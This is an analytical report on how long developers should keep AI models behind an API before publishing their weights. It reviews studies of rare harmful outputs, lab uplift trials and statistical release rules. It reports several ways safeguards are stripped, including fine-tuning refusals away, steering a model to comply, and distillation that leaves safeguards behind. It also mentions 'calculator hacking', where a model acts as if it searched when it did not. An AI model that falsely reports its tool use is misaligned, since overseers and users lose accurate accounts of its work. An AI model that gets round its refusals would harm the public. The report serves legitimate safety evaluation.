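Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous knowledge and skills in cyber attacks and CBRN weapons. The modified versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to other open-weight models. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to draw out the same kinds of capability from Inkling. Neither FAR.AI nor the other outside testers found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

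The company's post gives no scores for the modified versions and does not describe how much training they received. It describes training them to comply but no attempt to teach them more about biology or hacking, and a well-funded group could do both.

OpenAI's study did both. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in training models, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they removed the model's refusals, trained it on biology questions and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cyber attacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking problems with a known solution. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's hosted o3 model and three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

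The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3 on the cyber tests. In tests run with SecureBio, it was on average about level with o3, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 when R1 could also search the web. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

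Showing that a model is no better than o3 is reassuring only if one accepts OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below "High". On the Forecasting Research Institute's test, o3 had already reached the level at which the institute's median expert expected the yearly risk of a large epidemic to rise fivefold. OpenAI also offered o3 only as a hosted model, so it could still monitor o3's users.

The comparison with other open models is harder to interpret. On three of the four biology tests, at least one rival came close to the modified gpt-oss. On the fourth, on troubleshooting experiments, both the modified and the original gpt-oss were significantly better than all the rivals. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already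 available, which strengthens the case for releasing it. Treating every model the same way would be fairer but would cost much more.

These tests cover the modifications that a closed deployment leaves out, but they measure what the model can do, not how many people would try to use it for harm. Their results also go out of date. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the training methods and search tools it had in 2025, and people can use better ones with the same weights years later.

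### Years of later use

For a window of N silent units of exposure, the Jeffreys prior puts the chance that the next M units will also be silent at

√(N / (N + M))

If exposure after release is 99 times that of the window, this is √(1/100), or 10%. Under the flat prior it is 1%.

A ratio of 99 between later exposure and exposure during the window is not extreme. Six months with 10 million users followed by five years with 100 million gives about that ratio, as does a 23-day window followed by a little over six years at the same level of use. For at least an even chance that no catastrophic misuse is observed later, later exposure can be at most three times that of the window. Six months with none observed therefore support a better-than-even forecast of none for only the next 18 months at the same level of use.

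Those calculations assume that the provider recognises every attempt during the window. Because the provider would miss some attempts and discover others late, six months with no recognised attempt on the hypothetical service are equivalent to only 5.3 million user-months with complete detection. Ten million users would accumulate 99 times that many user-months in less than four and a half years.

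The formula also assumes that attempts are equally common per user-month before and after release. If they become k times as common, M has to be multiplied by k:

√(N / (N + kM))

Suppose the model is used N times through the API without catastrophic misuse, then M times after its weights are released, where M is 99 times N. If the rate of catastrophic misuse per use stays the same after release, the chance of seeing none in those M uses is 10%. If the rate rises by a factor k of 4, the chance falls to 5%. There are reasons to think that k is above 1. An API can deter people who intend misuse or lead them to use other tools, and safeguards can be removed once the weights are released. But nobody has measured k.

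Use of an old model usually declines as better ones appear, which lowers the chance of an attempt. If the weights start with 100 million users and lose half of them every year, total use over all the years after release is about 29 times that of the six-month window. The chance that no attempt ever occurs then rises to 18%, so at least one serious attempt is still likely. Most such attempts may fail, and some would have happened anyway with another model, so a 90% chance of an attempt implies a much lower chance of a catastrophe.

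### When comparable weights are already public

Defenders of open release have a good reply to these numbers. If people can already download an equally capable model, a misuser who downloads the new one gains nothing, and even a hundredfold increase in exposure adds no risk. The extra harm from a release is roughly

attempts × (chance of success with the new weights − chance with the best public alternative) × damage

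plus the harm from any attempts that happen only because of the release. When the difference in the middle is zero and the release prompts no new attempts, the number of downloads does not matter.

Both developers relied on this argument. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, partly because models at least as capable in the dangerous fields could already be downloaded. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI relied on this comparison more than in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights.

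The argument is weaker when the difference is small but not zero. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may slightly increase biological capability. If each new release raised a misuser's chance of success by 5% over the best public model, 15 releases would more than double it, even though each developer could truthfully call its contribution marginal.

Two equally capable models may also differ in how many people can use them. Thinking Machines says a finding of no new dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", and that it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, made harm easier. Lower running costs can also let more people use a model. Inkling 2 Small is more capable than Inkling but has 594 billion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion, so more people could run it.

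Whether the reply holds for Inkling 2 Small depends on which models count as alternatives. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model would be the highest-scoring open-weight model developed outside China once its weights are released. But Chinese models are just as easy to download, and at least one of them scored higher than Inkling 2 Small on each of the six coding tests that Thinking Machines lists. This makes the release less likely to add much, though coding scores are only indirect evidence about ability in biology.

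Keeping a hosted model's weights closed also protects less than it appears to if competitors can copy much of its capability before the weights are released. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba, which used them to help train its Qwen models. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when those answers contained little about either subject, and the stronger model's safeguards did not carry over.

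When comparable weights are already public, careful misusers can work unobserved with those, so they have little reason to try the hosted model. Detecting no misuse on the hosted model is therefore weak evidence about them. The developer also needs this evidence less, because releasing the weights would change little. A model well ahead of every public one would attract more of these people to the hosted service despite the monitoring, so detecting no misuse would be somewhat more informative. But losing the safeguards would also matter most for such a model, and the use of existing open-weight models cannot show how people would use it without them.

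## Evidence that needs fewer months

Several faster ways of studying AI misuse work like Bishop's proposal to test self-driving cars by counting crashes instead of deaths. Researchers measure an event common enough to count within days or weeks, and give an argument linking it to the rare one. This saves time, but the conclusion is no more reliable than the argument.

### Counting precursors

A precursor is something that usually comes before a serious attempt, such as a dangerous request or an early practical step. If a provider knows how many people reach an early stage and what share of them go further, it can multiply:

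attempts = people who ask × share who persist × share of those who are in earnest

Suppose 10,000 people a month ask the hypothetical service a dangerous question about pathogens. One in 100 of them returns to the subject over several weeks, and one in 100 of those who return is making a serious attempt. Multiplying these numbers gives one attempt a month, the rate assumed for this service. The provider can calculate this rate after a few weeks, even if it hasn't recognised any of the attempts.

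The count of 10,000 is precise, since chance would move it by only about 2% either way, but the two shares are guesses. If the 95% range for each share spans a factor of ten in either direction, and the two errors are independent, the range for the estimated rate of attempts spans a factor of 10^√2, or about 26, in either direction, from one attempt in two years to almost one a day. A third, equally uncertain share would raise the factor to 54. If the errors are fully correlated, perhaps because the same experts supplied both guesses, the factor for two shares is 100.

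The uncertainty also raises the average. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for quantities that multiply, the median is one attempt a month but the mean is about four, because the high values are much further from one than the low values are. An analyst who multiplies the best guesses and reports the result as the expected number of attempts will underestimate that number.

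Running the service for longer barely narrows this range, because four times as many questions would halve the 2% error in the count but would not change the guesses.

The provider could try to measure the shares by investigating people who asked. If it investigated 300 of them thoroughly and found no serious attempt, the zero-event bound would be one in 100, which still allows 100 attempts a month. To lower the bound to one attempt a month, it would have to investigate all 30,000 people who asked in three months and find no serious attempt. Counting attempts directly takes the same three months if monitoring misses none. Precursors therefore save time only when the shares come from another source, such as police records or long experience with an older model.

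The method also misses anyone who skips the precursor, such as a careful person who asks only harmless-looking questions. And the shares can change without warning. If a news story prompts thousands of curious people to ask about pathogens, the count rises, but the number of attempts may not.

### Forecasting a model's rarest answers

Other methods estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer if people sent it far more queries than testers can. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, build on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in a test that samples one answer. They call a query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability.

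If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%. In practice, a few queries are usually much more likely than the rest to produce one, and they account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set of queries.

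They first measure p for each query in a test set of between 100 and 1,000. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Then they take the ten highest scores and, for each, note the share of queries that score at least as high. To these ten points they fit a straight line:

log(share) = a × score + b

Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 predicts the score of the worst query in 100,000, and so its elicitation probability. This extrapolation is based on extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately straight.

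Because the line is straight, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The risk can then rise quickly, as a hypothetical example shows.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
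| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would very probably see no harmful answers. The forecast is that among 100,000 similar queries, at least one would produce a harmful answer after about 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries about each substance using a version of Claude trained only to be helpful. They then fitted the line to small samples and compared its forecasts with the actual results in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

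The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten across all settings, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. The bell curve gave too low a figure 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise hold back. For the chance of at least one harmful answer in as many as 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

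Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which researchers can calculate without generating any text. But a real model could word the same help in many ways. One experiment instead sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the experiment used only 10,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three powers of ten. They think the method could extend "seamlessly" to billions of queries, which seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points. If users of the invented service each sent about 100 messages a month, as ChatGPT's do, 10 million user-months would contain a billion messages, so forecasting from 1,000 test queries would mean extrapolating over six powers of ten. In another of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the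 excess grew as they extrapolated further. Forecasts that are too high err on the side of caution, but the growing excess suggests that the line may not stay straight.

The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries, only in greater number. Jones and colleagues considered people who do not adapt, but acknowledge that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test. A closed deployment could supply enough of them in a few weeks, although that is far too short a time for counting attempts.

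Publishing the weights breaks the assumption in a more basic way. The elicitation probabilities apply only to a model that still refuses. Once someone has trained the refusals away, those probabilities are no longer useful, and the quality of the model's answers matters instead.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by direct sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single answer per question can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at every step. Over 10,000 random samples per question, it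 gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Their remedy is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more readily, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change by giving each harmful answer the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

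The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

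In the same study, small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Another model reworded 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the refusals. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore almost no evidence about the answer the next person will get if they ask the same thing in different words.

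Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This is much easier than what Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first. If the split was random across individual rewordings, as Angell and colleagues' description suggests, both sets also contained versions of the same questions.

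The method needs access to the weights, which a developer has before release. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and nobody has yet shown that it works for long conversations or for models that reason before answering.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods that physicists use to study rare molecular events. So far they have only used them to measure how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is hard to read. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour from the network's structure, without finding an input that triggers it. Suppose a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time. Assuming the features are independent gives an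 estimate of 10^−40, which is far too low if they tend to be active together. The true chance would be 1% if they always were. The center reports that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Real conversations are a better guide to what people ask than invented queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them to forecast a new model's behaviour. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers check after release by grading real conversations in the same way.

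The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about tool use. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rate seen after release.

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
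| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the live service. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

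Developers could make a forecast with much less work by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than this assumption on average, and it was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. This partly supports the method, since a developer most needs a forecast when the new model behaves differently.

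Williams and colleagues also preregistered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. The threshold follows from the sample of about 700,000 conversations. At that rate, a new kind would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing any of them was at most 5%.

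This holds only if, as they assumed, the audit finds everything that appears at least ten times. Their evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new.

Even a perfect audit at this threshold would provide very little evidence about serious attempts. Suppose again that users of the invented service send 100 messages a month, and that the one attempt per 10 million user-months involves 250 messages. Attempt messages would then be one in 4 million, which is more than a hundred times rarer than the threshold. A random sample of 700,000 messages would have an 84% chance of containing none of them. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

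The sample also leaves out the places where someone misusing a model is most likely to be. It excludes API traffic, business accounts, temporary chats, the programming tool Codex, conversations with attached files and users who have opted out of having their data used to improve models. A developer whose closed deployment runs only through an API, as Mistral's did, could not assume that results from ordinary ChatGPT users apply to its customers.

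These rates measure how often the model complies, which makes them a poor count of precursors to serious misuse. The observed rate for help with violent wrongdoing went from 35.2 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 19.7, 24.9 and then 15.9 with its successors. The number of violent people using ChatGPT probably didn't fall by half in seven months, so a change in how often the models refuse is a likelier cause.

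Replaying conversations is still useful before a weight release because it needs no new users and no waiting. A small developer without logs can try it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. A developer could also remove its model's refusals, as OpenAI did for its adversarial fine-tuning tests, and replay the conversations with that version. This would show how the modified model answers the requests people already make, but not the requests they would make if they knew nobody was watching.

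### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these methods measures uplift. A randomised trial measures it directly, by giving the model to one group and not to another.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but all of them could search the internet. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

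The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

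The trial had too few events, which is also the problem with a deployment window. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. At the success rate they saw without the models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The same kind of test would need roughly 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

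The intermediate results somewhat favour the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices at single tasks, and weak evidence against a moderate one. A moderate effect could still matter, because a ratio of 1.4 would become about 2.7 if it multiplied across three independent stages of a project. However, the same analysis put the ratio for completing all three core tasks at only 1.3.

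*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey, taken before the results were known, of 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed. The second figure is five times the actual result, and the designers' own assumption, made after pilot testing, was almost eight times too high. The shares in a precursor calculation come from the same sort of judgement, so allowing for a tenfold error in each is not excessive.

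### Why computer tests gave a different answer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a similar comparison without a laboratory. Their 57 novices answered hard biology questions and solved design problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

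Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the physical work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published a co-author's reflections on the laboratory trial. According to these reflections, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps.

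Other obstacles may not last. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Novices also used the models badly, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models often scored higher alone than the novices they were assisting. Better models and more practised users could remove both problems, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Both studies used models from around mid-2025. No public laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have tested the much stronger models of 2026, so a developer about to publish such a model can't rely on the 2025 result.

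### Putting attempts and uplift together

A trial can measure how much the model helps because it includes people who don't have it. A closed deployment has no such comparison group, however long it lasts, so a provider that catches someone using its service to work on a pathogen does not learn whether that person would have got as far with a search engine. A trial can also test the model as it will be after release, with the refusals removed and nobody banning accounts.

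But the participants in a trial are paid volunteers who work on harmless materials for a fixed number of hours. The Boston novices did not have to obtain equipment, hide from the police or want to hurt anyone. Their results don't show how many people would try to cause harm, or how much longer someone who meant to would persist after failing for eight weeks. Evidence on those questions can only come from observing real users or real crimes.

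The two kinds of evidence can be combined for the invented service, which has one attempt a month, or 12 a year. Suppose, unrealistically, that the people behind these attempts are as able as the trial's novices, so that 6.6% would complete the laboratory work without a model. Completing that work is still much less than carrying out an attack. With the pooled ratio of 1.3 for the three core tasks, the model would add about one completion every four years. With 2.62, the top of the interval for the main outcome, it would add 1.3 a year, and at the bottom of that interval it would prevent some.

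A trial four times as large would roughly halve the uncertainty about uplift. But a laboratory trial of any size would not reveal an error in the assumed rate of attempts. If the true rate were one attempt a decade instead of one a month, all these figures would be 120 times too high.

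## Rules for ending or extending the window

Usage records and laboratory trials both leave the developer uncertain, so it needs a rule for when to publish the weights, keep waiting or withhold them. It can set a number of months or user-months, or make release depend on stated evidence.

### Months, user-months or evidence

Mistral set a date for publishing the weights of Large 4 and met it. Meta gave a looser timeline, promising in August 2026 to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It published an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October. A firm date is easy to check and lets customers plan, but it does not depend on how many people have used the model.

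The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to a rule based on evidence. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the measures for developers to consider under the code include phased access. Registered users get API access first, and others follow after "successful post-deployment monitoring", so the timing of wider access depends on what counts as successful.

The table compares the three kinds of rule on the invented service, assuming perfect and immediate detection. Under the evidence rule, the developer publishes once its record would be 20 times less likely if the rate were one attempt per 10 million user-months than if it were one per 100 million.

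| Rule | 10 million users, no attempts | 1 million users, no attempts | 10 million users, one attempt in month two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 60 million user-months | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months |
| Stated evidence | 3.3 months | 33 months | 5.9 months |

If the service attracts only a million users, the six-month rule has 45% power against the higher rate instead of 99.8%, but the developer still publishes the weights. The user-month rule prevents this by extending the window to five years, but few companies would hold a model that long. They would be tempted to give away access, which adds users quickly but may add few who would misuse the weights.

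Better monitoring shortens the wait only under the evidence rule. If there is no surfacing delay, doubling the detection sensitivity halves the wait. Kaur makes a similar point about tests with fixed prompts, where raising detection sensitivity is the only way to make a very rare harm feasible to detect.

An ambiguous incident, such as the chikungunya grant application that Anthropic investigated, changes nothing under the first two rules unless somebody overrides them. Under the evidence rule, the developer has to decide how much weight to give it.

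### A test that can stop at any time

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to examine evidence as it arrives and stop as soon as there is enough. His sequential test tracks the likelihood ratio between two possible rates. On the invented service the higher rate gives an average of t attempts in t months, and the lower rate gives 0.1t. After k recognised attempts, the Poisson formula gives

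likelihood ratio = 10^k × exp(−0.9 × t)

Without any attempts, the ratio falls to 1/20 after ln(20)/0.9 ≈ 3.3 months. Each recognised attempt multiplies the ratio by ten, an increase that takes ln(10)/0.9 ≈ 2.6 months to reverse. The developer can also set an upper limit, here 20, and withhold the weights if the ratio reaches it.

| Recognised attempts | Publish if no more by | Withhold if reached within |
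|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 months | – |
| 1 | 5.9 months | – |
| 2 | 8.4 months | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 11.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 13.6 months | 6.9 months |

The developer may check the record every day. Even with daily checks, if attempts occur once a month, the chance that the record ever reaches the limit for publishing is at most 5%. If they occur once every ten months, the record reaches that limit after 4.5 months on average, ignoring the limit for withholding.

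The outcome is less predictable when the true rate lies between the two rates. If the true rate is below about one attempt per 26 million user-months, the ratio drifts towards publication in the long run, so a developer that considers one per 30 million intolerable should choose a different pair of rates.

With 30% sensitivity and attempts taking an average of eight months to surface, the silent window grows from 3.3 months to 18 months. One recognised attempt adds about nine more months.

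The same test can handle ambiguous incidents. Suppose harmless research that investigators can't distinguish from a real attempt turns up once every two months, whatever the rate of real attempts. The developer expects 1.5 suspicious cases a month at the higher rate of attempts and 0.6 at the lower. Each case multiplies the ratio by 2.5 instead of ten and adds about one month to the window. If harmless cases turned up five times a month, each case would add less than a week, but there would be so many that the average wait at the lower rate of attempts would grow from 4.5 months to 42. Investigators can therefore shorten the window considerably by clearing innocent scientists quickly.

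The test measures only how often people try. If an investigation shows that the model brought someone much closer to a working weapon, that is also evidence of uplift, and the developer should not wait for a second case even if the table allows it.

### Why the rule has to come first

A developer might plan to publish after three months without an attempt, which gives 95% power to detect attempts that average one a month. If it investigates each attempt, bans the account and restarts the three months, it will eventually publish even if attempts continue at that rate, because a three-month gap will occur by chance. The probability that this happens within a year is 44%. The sequential test avoids this problem because it still counts earlier attempts.

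Reclassifying an incident has a similar effect. If a developer decides in month four that its one recognised attempt was probably harmless, it can publish immediately instead of waiting until month six. The decision may be correct, but staff who know that it affects the publication date are poorly placed to make it impartially.

Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before deciding on deployment. For a closed deployment, they would also need to register what counts as a serious attempt, who judges ambiguous cases, and what happens if the evidence never reaches either limit. Without a default for that last case, a company that has already promised open weights to its customers will probably release them.

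The developer can register the criteria without announcing a date. It could file them with an outside auditor, so that someone planning to misuse the weights wouldn't know what day to wait for.

### How much evidence the stakes require

The ratio of 1 to 20 resembles the usual 5% standard in statistics, but nothing about catastrophic misuse makes it the right one. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let the loss ratio be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay. Release has the lower expected cost when

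probability unsafe × cost of wrong release ≤ probability safe × cost of needless delay

Dividing both sides by the probability that the model is safe and by the cost of a wrong release shows that the odds on "unsafe" must be no higher than 1 / loss ratio. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the evidence must bring the likelihood ratio down to

threshold = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

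In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds, which gives a threshold of 1/100. If the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one, a test without failures needs 915 prompts to reach that threshold when the unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts. It needs 9,204 prompts at one failure in 1,000, 92,097 at one in 10,000, and over 921,000 at one in 100,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum.

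The next table applies the formula to the invented service, starting from even odds. In the last column, both rates are 100 times lower, at one attempt per billion user-months and one per 10 billion.

| Loss ratio | Silent months, perfect detection | With 30% sensitivity and an eight-month mean delay | Rates 100 times lower, perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 18 | 28 years |
| 100 | 5.1 | 25 | 43 years |
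| 1,000 | 7.7 | 33 | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 42 | 85 years |

Multiplying the loss ratio by 100 adds only about five months to the wait in the first column, because the wait grows with the logarithm of that ratio. The rarity of attempts affects the wait far more. So two people who disagree about how much harm a pandemic would do may still want windows of similar length, provided they agree on how often anyone tries to start one.

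Someone still has to estimate the loss ratio, which is the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, guesses that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. That estimate compares a world with such models to one without any, so a single release might add less. Greenblatt values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Suppose the damage is at the low end and lasts five years, while openness is worth $10 billion a year. A wrong release then costs $500 billion and a needless six-month delay costs $5 billion, so the loss ratio is 100. At the high end of the damage, the ratio is 1,000.

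The threshold depends as much on the prior odds as on the losses. With a loss ratio of 100, someone who starts at 100 to 1 against the higher rate gets a threshold of 1 and needs no window. Much of the disagreement about windows is probably about these odds, and data from the window can do little to settle it when attempts are very rare.

### When another month is worth its cost

Kaur's formula treats delay as a single loss and compares releasing with not releasing. A developer can also wait another month and then decide. Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer might learn something that month that would change its decision.

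Suppose the benefits of publication would be spread evenly over five years, so each month of delay loses about 1.7% of them. If attempts occur at the higher rate, publication would do net harm equal to 20 times the total benefits. Suppose also that the two rates are equally likely at the start and that detection is perfect. After 3.3 months with no detected attempts, publishing and never publishing have the same expected value. The table shows the value of extending the window by one month at that point.

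| Silent months so far | Chance that the next month changes the decision | Value of the next month, as a share of the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 12% | 51% |
| 4 | 11% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the developer saw one attempt in the fifth month, it would withhold the weights. After five months without an attempt, it would need to see two in the sixth. That is much less likely, but the harm avoided is large enough to make the sixth month worthwhile. The seventh month is barely worthwhile, and the eighth is not. The developer should therefore wait about seven months, roughly twice as long as the threshold alone suggests.

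For a service with 100,000 users, a month with no detected incidents lowers the odds of the higher misuse rate by less than 1%. Unless the developer was already close to undecided, that evidence can't change its decision, and the developer should spend the money on testing instead.

While it waits, a developer can also learn from other sources, such as an uplift trial or a competitor's release of equally capable weights. Thinking Machines notes that a model held back today may become less risky as outside defences improve. A developer that waits for this reason should say which improvement it expects and by when, since more months of API use without a detected incident wouldn't show whether defences had improved.

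### Widening access step by step

Thinking Machines wants to use the stages before publication to strengthen defences as well as to gather evidence. Vetted defenders would fine-tune the model to find and block attacks, and vetted safety researchers would study its weights directly. The company says the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' findings to remain relevant.

Choosing the most open option that the evidence supports works poorly for very rare misuse, because a stage yields almost no evidence about it. Three months without observed misuse would then justify publication to someone who was already optimistic, but would not change a pessimist's mind. Each stage also brings customers who expect the next one.

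Supporters of staged release can answer that software patched during early access stays patched, however many incidents are observed. This is a good reason for staged release in cybersecurity, where defenders can often fix a flaw within weeks, but a weaker one in biology, where a few months of preparation will not produce a vaccine for everyone.

### Relying on capability tests

Kaur concludes that when a harm is rare enough, developers should stop asking for larger tests of the same kind and rely on other evidence. Kaur is writing about fixed lists of prompts and doesn't claim that any particular weapons category is that rare, but the argument applies equally to user-months with no detected incidents. If incidents are too rare to count, a developer can at least test whether the model would help someone who tried to cause the harm.

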